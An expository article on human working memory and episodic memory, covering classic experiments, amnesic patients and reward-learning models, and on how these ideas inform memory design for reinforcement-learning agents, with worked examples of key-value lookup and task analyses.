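# Working memory and episodic memory as design targets for reinforcement-learning agents

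## What are working memory and episodic memory?

Working memory is the small store in which a person keeps information active while using it, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. Episodic memory is the large, lasting store of particular events, such as a conversation at a wedding that a photograph brings back years later. Psychologists drew the distinction in the second half of the twentieth century, partly from laboratory experiments and partly from patients who had lost one kind of memory and kept the other. Designers of artificial agents have borrowed both ideas for reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. Such a program often has to act on something it can no longer observe, so its designer must decide how much of the past to keep, in what form, and how the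 program will retrieve the relevant part.

### Working memory

In the early 1970s, the standard account of memory held that information passed through a single short-term store on its way to long-term memory. People also used this store to rehearse, choose strategies and decide how to respond. Two British psychologists, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch, reasoned that if this account were right, filling the store should make thinking break down. They had students repeat up to eight digits aloud while reasoning, following prose or learning lists of words. The result surprised them, as Baddeley (2021) recalls in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*. Repeating eight digits slowed responses on the reasoning task by only about 50 per cent, and errors stayed at around 5 per cent whatever the load. With three digits or letters, neither the memory task nor the task done alongside it suffered,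 according to *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a lecture on the field's disputes.

Baddeley and Hitch concluded in 1974 that remembering digits took up one part of a larger system, which they named working memory to stress its function over its storage capacity. In their model, an attentional controller called the central executive draws on two temporary stores, the phonological loop for speech sounds and the visuospatial sketchpad for images and locations. Working memory keeps a small amount of information active, which fades within seconds unless the person rehearses it. It also manipulates that information, as in mental arithmetic, where a person must hold one partial result while computing the next.

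Why the contents fade is still uncertain. In early experiments, people recalled about 90 per cent of words from five-word lists when each word had one syllable, but only about 50 per cent when each had five. This suggested that the memory trace decays in about two seconds unless rehearsal refreshes it. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, accept that later work has cast doubt on the effect of word duration and decay over time, and they expect the question to stay open until better methods are available.

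Estimates of capacity have also fallen. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, the psychologist George Miller (1956) noted that people can repeat back about seven digits and that sevens turned up in several other tasks, but he suspected that this was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". His idea of the chunk has lasted better. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) defines a chunk as a set of concepts with strong associations to one another and much weaker associations to the other chunks in use. Someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the string "fbicbsibmirs", for example, can remember its twelve letters as four chunks. Experimenters can therefore learn little about capacity from a count of recalled items unless they know how people grouped them. Cowan reviewed experiments in which grouping was difficult, either because too much arrived at once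 or because participants had to keep repeating an irrelevant word, and found that the estimates fell between three and five chunks, with an average of about four.

A limit of four items summarizes the results for familiar units fairly well, but it poorly predicts how much people will recall of any particular material. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews experiments that support a limit on chunks. With rehearsal blocked, people recalled about three chunks whether a chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair. But *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives spans of about eight digits, close to six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* shows that researchers still disagree about how to define and measure the limit. Cowan left out tasks in which a person compares each new item with the one that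 came, say, three places earlier, because the constant updating may itself use up capacity, and this exclusion matters for machines as well as people.

### Episodic memory

The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced episodic memory in 1972 as a contrast to semantic memory, a person's general knowledge of words, concepts and facts. A person uses semantic memory to know that Paris is the capital of France, and episodic memory to remember the afternoon they got lost there. Renoult and Rugg's *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* quotes the original definition of episodic memory as a system for "temporally dated episodes or events" and their relations in time and space. According to the paper, Tulving treated the distinction in 1972 as a convenient way to sort findings. By 1983 he held that the two were separate systems, each able to operate without the other,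 though in practice they interact almost constantly.

In *Episodic Memory*, Tulving (2002) acknowledged that the early version of the concept was incomplete. Most memory experiments tested people on what was in a list they had learned, but an episodic memory also includes where and when something happened. People can also correctly recognize a word from a list without remembering the moment they saw it. Tulving therefore added re-experience to the definition, so that remembering an event means mentally travelling back to it, aware that it happened to oneself. Tulving thought this ability was probably unique to humans, and used the term "episodic-like" for the memory of scrub jays, birds that hide food and learn from past events without any such awareness. By that standard, the artificial memory stores in RL are at most episodic-like.

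Engineers have taken more interest in how episodic memories form and how people recall them. One experience is enough to leave a record. Recall begins when a cue meets the stored trace, which Tulving called ecphory. The cue may be only a fragment of the event, and researchers now call recovering the rest pattern completion. The resulting memory may not be an exact copy, since it depends on the cue and the person's state of mind and draws on general knowledge. Recalling an event can also change the record of it. Renoult and Rugg add that Tulving considered information from a single event more fragile than facts a person has gone over many times, although the difference in practice makes a fair comparison difficult.

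### Evidence from patients

In the 1950s the surgeon William Scoville removed part of the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain. Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., had epilepsy. His seizures eased after the operation, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new events and facts. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* reports that he could still hold information in mind for about 30 seconds. In 1957 Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the same kind of severe memory loss in eight patients with hippocampal damage on both sides. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* summarises later tests in which patients with medial temporal damage recalled short words as well as healthy people did after delays of up to 12 seconds.

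These cases alone don't establish that short-term and long-term memory are separate stores. Remembering something for half a minute may simply be easier than remembering it for a day, so that brain damage shows up first in the harder task. Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington ruled out that explanation with patients who had the opposite problem, the most famous being a man known as K.F. These patients could repeat back only about two digits, yet Baddeley notes that they transferred new information into long-term memory apparently as normal. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite deficits a double dissociation, and it is hard to explain with a single store. The patients are also evidence against the idea that everything must pass through one general-purpose short-term store, because people with so little short-term capacity would then have struggled with almost all thinking, and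 these patients did not.

The cases of H.M. and K.F. separate short-term from long-term memory as a whole. Within long-term memory, the case of Tulving's patient K.C. helps separate episodic memory from factual knowledge. After a motorcycle accident at age 30, K.C. could not recollect any event from his life beyond the last minute or two, but he kept his intelligence, his short-term memory and most of the factual knowledge he had before the accident. Tulving and colleagues taught him 64 three-word sentences over many spaced trials and, in another experiment, 96 joking definitions ("performs a daily massage" for a toothbrush). K.C. learned substantial portions of both and retained them for weeks and months, though he did not remember ever visiting the laboratory. Sceptics reply that such patients may retain a trace of episodic memory too slight to detect, and the patients are too rare for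 most researchers to check. Still, it is hard to see how an injury could take away so much of one kind of memory and spare so much of another if the healthy brain had no such division.

### How the two interact

Working memory and episodic memory can be separate without being independent. P.V., an Italian patient with a very narrow deficit in verbal short-term memory, learned pairs of Italian words at a normal rate, but she learned none of eight Russian words in the time every healthy participant took to learn them all. Learning an unfamiliar sound permanently seems to require holding it in mind briefly first. The dependence may also run the other way. *Short-term retention of relational memory in amnesia revisited* compared five amnesic patients with eight matched volunteers and concluded that even short-term memory for relations depends on an intact hippocampus.

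Baddeley's original model of working memory could not explain how some amnesic patients remembered stories. Two highly intelligent patients recalled a story well immediately after hearing it but scored zero after a delay. A paragraph is far more than the phonological loop can hold, and their long-term memory was too impaired to make up the difference. In 2000, Baddeley therefore added a fourth component, the episodic buffer, a temporary store of limited capacity that holds sounds, images and meanings bound together into single episodes and exchanges information with long-term memory. Despite its name, the buffer is part of working memory and stores nothing permanently. Hitch and colleagues now equate it with the current focus of attention. They also no longer assume that binding needs the central executive, because a demanding side task harmed memory for combinations of colour and shape no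 more than memory for colours or shapes alone.

Hoskin, Bornstein and colleagues (2018), in *Refresh my memory*, looked for episodic recall in a task that should not require it, keeping four words in mind over an 18-second delay. Recalling one thing from an occasion tends to bring back other things from the same occasion. If episodic memory is at work during the delay, it should therefore bring back words that the person once learned alongside the four targets.

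Fifteen students first learned six sets of 12 words, each set with its own photograph of a landmark. On each of 54 later trials, they saw four words from one set, without the photograph, and recalled them aloud after a delay. They counted backwards in sevens throughout the delay on a third of the trials, counted for only the middle six seconds on another third, and had no distraction on the rest. When they counted throughout the delay, the students wrongly recalled an average of 3.40 words from the same set as the targets, compared with 1.29 expected from random substitution. Without distraction they made barely one error each, but even those errors came from the same set more often than expected by chance (0.40 against 0.13).

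Such a small number of errors is weak evidence, and the second experiment measured speed instead. The analysis covered 80 students, who held four words in memory through an undisturbed delay and then judged whether a single probe word was one of them. Accuracy was around 95 per cent for every type of probe. The students took longer to reject a word from the same set as the targets than a word from a different set. Their response times, standardised within each person, were 0.14 and −0.03 respectively. The correct answer was "no" for both types of probe, so the choice of response cannot explain the difference.

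In the third experiment, 36 people did the same task in a brain scanner. Their word sets came with pictures of faces or scenes on the left or right of the screen, and a classifier learned to recognise these four contexts from brain activity with 67 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 25 per cent. People rejected a probe more slowly when their brain activity during the preceding delay more strongly resembled the probe's context. Activity during the presentation of the targets or the probe did not show this relationship. The average slowdown from the second experiment did not recur. A slowdown appeared only on trials where participants could later name the targets' context, and they had learned the contexts badly, with 41 per cent correct on a four-way choice. This result is weaker evidence than a replication of the average slowdown would have been, and the scanner result is a correlation.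 Together, the experiments make a good case that episodic recall influences working memory. Hoskin and colleagues leave open whether this influence is useful, for example by refreshing contents that have begun to fade.

### Properties that a designer might copy

The table sets the two memories side by side. The figures for capacity and duration follow Finley (2025), in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*.

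| Property | Working memory | Episodic memory |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About four chunks, varying with the material | No practical limit |
| Duration | About 15–20 seconds without rehearsal | Up to a lifetime |
| Writing | Immediate, with frequent updating | After one exposure, together with the context |
| Retrieval | Direct, because the contents are already active | By a cue, which may be partial and may fail |
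| Forgetting | Fast once rehearsal stops; the cause is in dispute | Slower; recall can also alter the record |

A designer can decide on each of these rows separately. A machine's working memory need not lose its contents after 20 seconds, as a person's does. In *A Proposal for Intelligent Agents with Episodic Memory*, Murphy, Vacaro and colleagues (2020) require an artificial episodic memory to store an experience accurately after a single exposure, retrieve it from a partial cue, and have room for a large amount of experience. They also warn that RL researchers often use the term "episodic memory" more narrowly than psychologists do. In many agents, the store holds earlier internal states of a neural network, and nobody can decode those states back into the original events.

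### Terms from reinforcement learning

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulated building or the surroundings of a physical robot. At each time step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is simply a number. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes and remembers. Training aims to make the return as large as possible, where the return is the total reward that follows a given moment, usually with later rewards discounted:

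G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the return.

Memory helps an agent only when the current observation lacks something the agent needs, as happens in the many tasks that are only partially observable. For example, a delivery robot that receives a room number at the front desk must remember it while riding a lift with no signs, and a robot that passed a charging point yesterday will do better if it can find its way back.

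In psychology, an "episode" is a remembered event, but in RL it is one run of a task from start to reset, such as a single game. One RL episode can contain many events worth remembering. Both meanings appear in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, by Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues (2019). Their agent has an "episodic memory" that it fills during each RL episode and wipes at the end, so it has none of the permanence that Tulving had in mind.

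### Slow learning, fast storage and key-value lookup

A neural network learns by changing its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Training adjusts them a little at a time, so learning something usually takes many repetitions. K.C.'s gradual learning of sentences was somewhat similar. Weights are poorly suited to storing a fact that the agent encountered once, ten seconds ago, so designers keep such facts in storage that can change in a single step while the weights stay the same. For working memory, they usually use the recurrent state, a fixed-size vector that a recurrent network carries from each step to the next and updates as observations arrive. The usual stand-in for episodic memory is an external store, which adds each experience as a separate entry and leaves older entries unchanged until space runs out. The network still has to learn how to use what it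 reads from either, and it does so slowly, through its weights.

To find an entry again, many such stores use key-value lookup. Each entry has a key, a list of numbers that describes a situation, and a value, which is the information to return. The agent turns its present situation into a query of the same form as the keys, compares the two, and gets back an average of the values in which close matches count for most. Faulkner and colleagues take the nearest entries and weight each in proportion to

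1 / (ε + d²)

where d is the distance between query and key, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weights then shrink or grow together until they add up to one.

Suppose the delivery robot has stored three places. Each key is a pair of numbers that summarises the view from that place, and each value is the distance in metres from there to the charging point. The robot's current view gives the query (2, 1). We set ε = 1 to keep the arithmetic easy, and the lookup runs as follows.

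| Stored key | d² | 1 / (1 + d²) | Final weight | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 8 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| (2, 4) | 9 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 |

The store returns 0.625 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.125 × 0 = 6 metres. This is a weighted average, unlike a person's memory of one particular afternoon, and no stored place was 6 metres from the charger. A smaller ε makes the lookup more selective. With ε = 0.001 and a query of exactly (2, 2), the result is within a centimetre of 8 metres.

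A partial cue is riskier. Murphy and colleagues suggest ignoring the missing numbers. But if the robot knows only that the first number is 2, the first and third entries match perfectly, and with ε = 1 the lookup returns 4 metres, halfway between 8 metres for one place and 0 metres for the charger itself.

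## What does each memory contribute when people learn from reward?

People use both working memory and episodic memory when they learn from reward, even in tasks they could learn without either. Psychologists long explained this learning with a single slow process, in which a person keeps an estimate of how much reward each action brings and adjusts it a little after every outcome. The size of the adjustment depends on the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. This process needs neither memory because it updates the running estimate without storing individual outcomes.

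### Learning which key to press

In 2012 Anne Collins and Michael Frank introduced a task that shows what working memory contributes to learning by varying how much there is to learn. A person sees one picture at a time, such as a cat or a cow, and presses one of three keys. The screen then shows "correct" or "incorrect". Each picture has one correct key for the whole block. Two pictures may share a key, so people can't work out one answer from another. Collins, Ciullo and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 people as they did a version of this task (*Working Memory Load Strengthens Reward Prediction Errors*, 2017). The number of pictures in a block, called the set size, ranged from one to six, and each picture appeared 12 times in mixed order.

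If people learned only by slow adjustment, set size should make no difference, since they get 12 chances with each picture however many others are in the block. Working memory should work less well in larger sets because there is more to hold at once and more trials pass before the same picture returns.

The model has two components that compete to choose the key. The first is a slow value learner, which keeps an estimate Q for each pairing of a picture with a key. After each press it updates the estimate for that pairing:

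Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 for a correct press and 0 for an incorrect one, and α is the learning rate. Q starts at 1/3, because one key in three is correct. The working-memory component keeps its own number W for each pairing. It has a learning rate of 1, so the latest outcome replaces the old number completely. On later trials, W drifts back towards its starting value at a rate φ:

W ← W + φ(1/3 − W)

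With α = 0.07 and φ = 0.3, which are close to the averages Collins and colleagues fitted to their participants, one correct press raises Q from 0.33 to only 0.38 but raises W to 1. W then falls to 0.80 after one trial with another picture, and to 0.45 after five.

Each component converts its numbers into a probability for each key, favouring the key with the highest number. The model then takes a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities. The weight on working memory is

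w = ρ × min(1, K / n)

where n is the set size, K is the person's capacity in pictures, and ρ is their overall reliance on working memory. The value learner gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. With K = 3 and ρ = 0.9, a set of two pictures fits within capacity, so w = 0.9. A set of six is twice the capacity, so w = 0.9 × 3/6 = 0.45. Suppose that working memory would choose the correct key 95 per cent of the time and the value learner 50 per cent. The person would then be right on about 90 per cent of trials with two pictures and 70 per cent with six.

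In the 2017 version, this formula sets only the starting weight. After each correct press, the weight shifts towards whichever component better predicted success. As the value learner improves, choices therefore tend to rely more on it and less on working memory.

The participants behaved much as the model predicts. They were less accurate in larger sets (t = −3.4) and when more trials had passed since their last correct press for the same picture (t = −3.2). Delay reduced accuracy more in larger sets, and the effects of set size and delay both shrank with practice. The combined model fitted 23 of the 26 people better than a value learner alone. It also fitted 21 of them better than a value learner with a separate learning rate for each set size, which can reproduce slower learning in large sets but does not explain why delay matters less with practice. The average fitted capacity was 4.08,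 close to Cowan's estimate of four chunks, but this agreement is weakened by the fitting procedure, which considered only whole numbers from one to five.

Other work suggests that the slow component can fail separately. In *Lowered inter-stimulus discriminability hurts incremental contributions to learning*, similar-looking pictures reduced accuracy in sets of six but made no reliable difference in sets of three. The distinction also matters for diagnosis. *Linking reinforcement learning, working memory, and choice dynamics to age and symptoms* (Frogner, Dahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people with schizophrenia seemed to have trouble learning from reward, but their use of working memory accounted for the whole deficit.

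### Fast learning and later retention

Working memory speeds up learning, but what people learn this way may not last. In *The Tortoise and the Hare*, Collins (2018) had 85 students learn the correct responses to pictures in sets of three or six. After an unrelated memory task of about 11 minutes, the students took a surprise test on 54 of the pictures, without feedback. They had ended the learning phase more accurate on the small sets, but on the test 58 of the 85 did better with pictures from the large sets. The reversal was even stronger for pictures they had answered correctly on all of the last six presentations, so a difference in final accuracy can't explain it.

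Collins proposed that working memory contributes to the expectation from which the slow learner computes its prediction error:

error = r − [wW + (1 − w)Q]

Suppose Q is 0.4, W is 1, and the person presses the correct key. On its own, the value learner would have an error of 0.6. With w = 0.45, the error falls to 0.33. With w = 0.9, it falls to 0.06, so the slow estimate hardly changes. The brain scans from 2017 fit this explanation. Prediction-error signals in the striatum, a region that receives dopamine and helps people learn from reward, were weaker when the set was small enough for working memory to handle.

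Working memory may also affect what the slow process learns about. In *Working memory as a representational template for reinforcement learning* (Shibata, Klar and colleagues, 2024), people learned whether to respond left or right to coloured shapes, and after each choice they took a short memory test on the shape they had just seen. In some blocks the test asked about colour or shape separately, and in others about the whole object. Separate questions brought people's choices closer to a sensible strategy when the rule depended on a single feature. Whole-object questions did not do the same when the rule depended on the whole object, and matching the questions to the rule did not improve accuracy for either kind of rule. The experiment modestly supports the idea that working memory supplies the description of a situation to which people attach rewards.

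### Value or habit?

The original model assumes that the slow component learns which actions pay. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, questioned that assumption with seven sets of data from 594 people, including children and patients with schizophrenia. The new model keeps working memory but replaces the value learner with a habit:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

The reward r no longer appears, so pressing a key in response to a picture strengthens the association between the two whether the press was right or wrong. Such a habit is useless for finding rewards on its own, and it performed at chance in simulated choices between two options. It does much better when combined with working memory, which steers the person towards keys that were recently correct. The person presses those keys more often, and the repetition builds a good habit.

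In most tasks the two models predict almost the same choices, because people mostly repeat actions that were rewarded. Their predictions can differ for errors when there is more than one wrong action. Suppose key 2 is correct for a triangle and someone has already pressed key 1 twice. With α = 0.07, a value learner's estimate for key 1 has fallen from 0.33 to 0.29, below that of the untried key 3, so key 3 is the more likely next error. The habit for key 1, by contrast, has risen to 0.42, which makes key 1 the more likely error.

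For each error, Collins counted how often the person had already made the same mistake with that picture and how often they had made the other possible mistake. When the set of pictures was small, people clearly avoided their earlier mistakes. This avoidance disappeared with sets of six pictures in four of the five data sets that included them. Late in learning, people in two data sets were more likely to repeat the mistake they had made more often.

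Making the value learner ignore failures was not enough to reproduce this pattern. Working memory still has some influence in large sets and still steers people away from old mistakes, so the slow process must push them toward repeating those mistakes. The habit model does this, and it fit best in all six data sets with reliable feedback and in a seventh, where 34 people received misleading feedback on some trials. The seventh matters because unreliable feedback gives people more reason to average rewards over time.

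These results are strong evidence against the standard value learner in this task, but they don't rule out value learning altogether. A model with working memory, habit and value learning also reproduced the errors, although it fitted no better than the simpler model. Reward may also still affect habit in the winning model, because the model's equations allow smaller updates after errors than after successes.

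The surprise test from 2018 provides evidence for both sides. For some pictures, students had pressed one wrong key more often than the other during learning. When they got such a picture wrong on the test, they chose the mistake they had made more often 73 per cent of the time, as expected if they had formed a habit. But a habit should also grow with every correct press, and students remembered the small sets worse even though they had pressed correctly more often in them. A habit model could explain this only if working memory also slowed the growth of habits.

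### When single events help

In the key-pressing task, the same picture returns a dozen times within minutes. Ordinary life is less repetitive, and Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw (2017) start from this difference in *Reinforcement learning and episodic memory in humans and animals*. If a situation never recurs in exactly the same form, a separate running average for each situation would have almost no data. A person with episodic memory can instead recall a few similar events and estimate an action's value from what followed it then, much as the delivery robot's lookup combined its stored places. Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan had earlier proposed that the hippocampus plays such a role at the start of learning.

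Gershman and Daw add that individual memories can connect an action to a reward that comes much later. Individual memories also preserve details whose importance was not obvious at the time. For example, someone's memory of an evening at a restaurant might help them work out which dish made them ill, but their average opinion of the restaurant won't.

But one event can be a poor guide. If payoffs vary at random around a stable average, an estimate from 20 independent outcomes typically has an error about 4.5 times smaller than an estimate from one. Episodic memory can therefore help most when a person has few relevant outcomes, or when a recent change has made the older ones misleading.

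People seem to recall single events even when a running average would do. Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues (2017), in *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*, first compared two models on a standard repeated-choice task. One kept a running average of rewards, and the other estimated value at the moment of choice by recalling individual past outcomes. The recall model fitted both choices and brain activity better. This result alone is limited evidence, because over many choices, recalling mostly recent outcomes produces behaviour much like that of a running average.

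In the second experiment, a more direct test of the idea, Bornstein and colleagues gave participants incidental reminders of particular past decisions. The action they had taken on the reminded trial and the reward they had received both strongly influenced their next choice. A running average can't explain this effect because it doesn't store individual trials.

Recalling one event can also bring back others from the same context. Bornstein and Norman (2017), in *Reinstated episodic context guides sampling-based decisions for reward*, found that when people recalled a past choice, other choices from the same context also influenced their next one. Hoskin and colleagues saw a similar effect with sets of words. The extra memories may be irrelevant to a decision about reward, and choices can then differ sharply from what a running average of past rewards would predict.

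*Uncertainty alters the balance between incremental learning and episodic memory* (Nicholas, Daw and colleagues, 2022) examines when people rely more on single events. In the study, 254 participants repeatedly chose between cards from two coloured decks and won up to a dollar each time. At any moment, one deck paid 63 cents on average and the other paid 37. The decks swapped these averages about every 10 trials in one environment and every 20 in the other. Each card also showed an object. The object on a chosen card could return once, 9 to 30 trials later, and choosing it again would pay the same amount.

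In some trials, the two sources of information conflicted. A card from the lucky deck might show an umbrella that had paid nothing the first time. Someone relying on the deck's average would take the card, while someone who remembered the umbrella would avoid it.

Participants remembered individual payoffs and chose old objects more often when those objects had paid well (coefficient 0.621, 95 per cent interval 0.527 to 0.713). When the deck and the object favoured different choices, participants relied on the object more often in the environment with frequent swaps. That effect was small (0.092, interval 0.018 to 0.164), but a second sample of 223 people showed the same overall trade-off. Choices based on the object took longer, perhaps because recalling an event takes more time than consulting an average.

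Nicholas and colleagues then estimated each participant's uncertainty about the decks from trial to trial. Reliance on remembered objects rose with this uncertainty (coefficient 2.133, interval 0.7 to 3.535). This coefficient is larger than the one for the environments mainly because of scale, as average uncertainty differed between the two environments by only 0.015.

### Is limited capacity useful?

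Agent designers can learn more from when each memory helps than from the exact size of its effect in people. Working memory helps before slower learning has caught up, and episodic memory of single events helps when experience is scarce or the world has just changed. The experiments also suggest that an agent should change how much it relies on each source as that source becomes more or less reliable, since a fixed balance would suit only some stages of learning.

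An agent need not struggle with six pictures just because people do, since a computer can easily store six answers exactly. Human capacity may be limited by the energy needed to keep neurons active or by interference between similar memories. A designer has no reason to reproduce those problems unless the limit itself improves behaviour, as several researchers have argued it does.

*A rate-distortion theory analysis of human bounded rational learning* proposes that the set-size effect is a sensible response to limited resources, as an alternative to Collins and Frank's explanation that memory decays. Rate-distortion theory studies how accurate a message can be when it can carry only limited information. If all three keys are equally likely, specifying the correct key for each picture takes about 3.2 bits for two pictures and about 9.5 bits for six. A learner with a fixed capacity must therefore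 accept more errors in the larger set. This may explain why people perform as they do, but it shows only how to make the best use of a limited capacity, and an agent with more capacity would make fewer errors.

A stronger, disputed claim is that a small memory helps people notice patterns. In the 1990s Yaakov Kareev pointed out that small samples tend to exaggerate correlations, so someone who can consider only a few cases at once may detect a real relationship sooner. Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson replied in 2005 that small samples also make unrelated things look related, and that the advantage disappears once these false alarms count as errors. Kareev disagreed with their analysis.

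Neural networks allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can change the memory and keep the task the same. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences with embedded clauses. The network failed when it had its full memory from the start, but succeeded when Elman cleared its memory every three or four words at first and then gradually lengthened the interval. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found in 1999 that networks could learn such languages without this restriction. As they made the artificial languages more like English, limiting memory hindered learning.

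Collins also suggested in 2018 that a weak long-term association might be an advantage if problems that demand very fast learning also tend to change quickly, because it would be easier to replace. The interference could instead be a side effect of how the brain combines the two systems. The data slightly favour a side effect, since a model that let working memory influence choice and slow learning by different amounts fitted no better than one that tied the two influences together.

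An agent doesn't need a small memory to adapt to a changing world, even if weak associations help it adapt. The best-fitting model in Nicholas and colleagues' experiment gave recent outcomes more weight when its estimate of the decks was uncertain, and less as that estimate became reliable. The model had no limit on how many items it could hold.

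## When does a task need one memory rather than the other?

An agent needs memory when two situations look the same but require different actions. In an example from *Robocasa-Mem* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for robots, the camera image doesn't show whether the robot has already added sugar to a cup of water, because the sugar has dissolved. Even a long task doesn't require memory if the robot can make each decision from what it currently sees.

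Which memory would help depends on how the agent can get from its present situation back to the missing information. Researchers have studied this mainly by working out which remembered observations would settle the choice, or by counting how many steps back the information lies.

### Telling similar situations apart

Zilli and Hasselmo (2008), in *The Influence of Markov Decision Process Structure on the Possible Strategic Use*, describe a task as a set of hidden states, each a full description of the situation, including anything the agent can't observe. When several hidden states produce the same observation, the agent must use memory to work out which one it is in.

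To make this calculable, Zilli and Hasselmo define the two memories narrowly. Working memory is a single past observation that the agent chose to hold and keeps until it holds another. The agent knows how many steps old that observation is. Episodic memory is a complete record of past observations in order. The agent uses its current observation as a cue to find the last time it observed the same thing, then steps forward through the observations that followed. This is much simpler than human episodic memory, so they named it content-addressable sequential retrieval. They assume it has unlimited capacity and makes no mistakes.

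A simple example is alternation, a standard memory test for rats. The rat runs up the stem of a T-shaped maze, turns left or right at the junction, and gets a reward only if it turns the opposite way from last time. A simplified version has five places: the junction, the two arms, and a return path from each arm. The junction always looks the same, but it corresponds to two hidden states, one where a right turn is rewarded and one where a left turn is.

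After turning left, the agent passes through the left arm and along the left return path back to the junction. If it has kept the left arm in working memory, it can use that memory to choose a right turn next. With episodic memory, it doesn't need to keep anything in mind along the way. It uses the junction as a cue to recall its previous visit there, steps forward once in that memory to find the left arm, and turns right.

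A disambiguation matrix gives the probability that the agent is in each of several hidden states that look alike, given what it has in memory. Each row is one thing the agent may have in memory, and each column is one of the states. The table combines rows from several of these matrices.

| In memory at the junction | Right turn pays | Left turn pays |
|---|---|---|
| Held: left arm, two steps old | 1 | 0 |
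| Held: right arm, two steps old | 0 | 1 |
| Held: junction, three steps old | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recalled: left arm, one step after the last junction | 1 | 0 |
| Recalled: right arm, one step after the last junction | 0 | 1 |

Holding the junction itself is useless, because it looked the same on every visit.

For working memory, Zilli and Hasselmo imagine an agent that acts at random, and write the chances of moving between hidden states in one step as a matrix N. The chances over i steps are then Nⁱ. The disambiguation matrix keeps only the rows for observations the agent could have held i steps ago and the columns for the states that look alike. Recall needs a different calculation, because the time since the cue last appeared can vary. They treat the look-alike states as end points and calculate which one the agent will reach first from everywhere else:

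B = (I − Q)⁻¹R

Here Q contains the probabilities of moving among the other states, R contains the probabilities of moving from those states to an end point, and I is the identity matrix. From the left arm, the agent always first reaches the junction where a right turn is rewarded, so the left arm's row of B is 1 and 0.

### When the last response misleads

Working memory is no longer enough in cued alternation. The junction now shows either a green or a cyan signal at random, and the agent must alternate separately for each. Suppose it turns left on a green trial and then right on a cyan trial. When green comes up again, the correct turn is right, but reversing its last turn would send the agent left. Recall still works because the green signal now serves as the cue. The agent recalls the last green trial, steps forward in memory to the left arm, and turns right, however many cyan trials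 came in between.

Remembering the last turn still helps. Half the time the previous trial had the same signal, so the last turn determines the correct one, and the rest of the time it gives no information. If the agent has been turning at random, memory of the last turn therefore indicates the correct one with probability 0.75. An agent that always reverses its last turn does a little worse, because it is correct only when the same signal last appeared an odd number of trials ago, which has probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. In Zilli and Hasselmo's earlier simulations, an agent with only working memory was correct about two-thirds of the time.

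This works only if recall finds the most recent match. The delivery robot's lookup averaged the closest entries in its store. A store of green trials would contain many equally close entries, some followed by a left turn and some by a right, so their average would not help decide which turn is due. A designer would have to record the time in each key or return only the latest match. Zilli and Hasselmo (2008), in *Analyses of Markov decision process structure regarding the possible strategic use*, defend the most-recent rule mainly because it seems to match how people remember, keeps the analysis simple, and worked in earlier simulations. They suggest that people recall older events by using a more specific cue, such as "cinema" and "blind date" together.

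### When recall fails or one item is too few

Recall from the current cue can also be less useful than working memory. In the non-match to lever task, the agent first presses the only lever available. Both levers then become available, and it must press the one it didn't press before. Holding the first lever in working memory is enough to solve the task. Recall gives only partial information, and one likely reason is that the agent can wander back and forth between the levers. It may have last seen the lever in front of it only a moment ago, in which case the record from that point on doesn't include the first press.

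Two tests from human psychology require holding more than one item in memory. In one of them, the 2-back task, a person sees a stream of cues and responds whenever the current cue matches the one from two places earlier. Zilli and Hasselmo found that no single held cue fully identified the hidden state, but that the last two cues together did. Their criterion is stricter than the response requires, since the cue from two places back is enough to judge a match. Updating is harder, because the agent must also keep the cue from one place back for the next judgement. If it had room for only one cue, it would have to keep that cue for two steps and could be sure of only every second answer.

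The 1-2-AX task requires an agent to remember items for different lengths of time. The agent sees a digit, 1 or 2, and then between one and four pairs of letters before the next digit. After a 1, it must respond to an X that immediately follows an A. After a 2, it must respond to a Y that immediately follows a B. In the sequence 2-A-Z-B-Y-1-C-Z-B-Y-C-X-A-X, the first Y is a target, but the second isn't, because the latest digit is now 1. The final X is also a target. The agent must therefore replace the letter at every step while keeping the digit.

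The previous letter and a digit from two, four or six steps back together determine the choice. A digit from eight steps back may be out of date. In 1-A-X-2-B-Y-2-A-X, the 1 comes eight steps before the final X, but two newer digits have appeared since. An agent avoids this problem if it replaces the held digit whenever a new one arrives. Designers of recurrent networks use gates for this kind of selective updating. Recall cued by the current symbol doesn't help, because the last X may be any number of symbols back, so no fixed number of steps forward from it reliably reaches the latest digit or the previous letter.

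The table shows which kinds of memory give the agent enough information to choose correctly every time.

| Task | One held observation | Two held observations | Recall from the current cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Cued alternation | No | Not tested | Yes |
| Non-match to lever | Yes | Not needed | No |
| 2-back | No | Yes | No |
| 1-2-AX | No | Yes | No |

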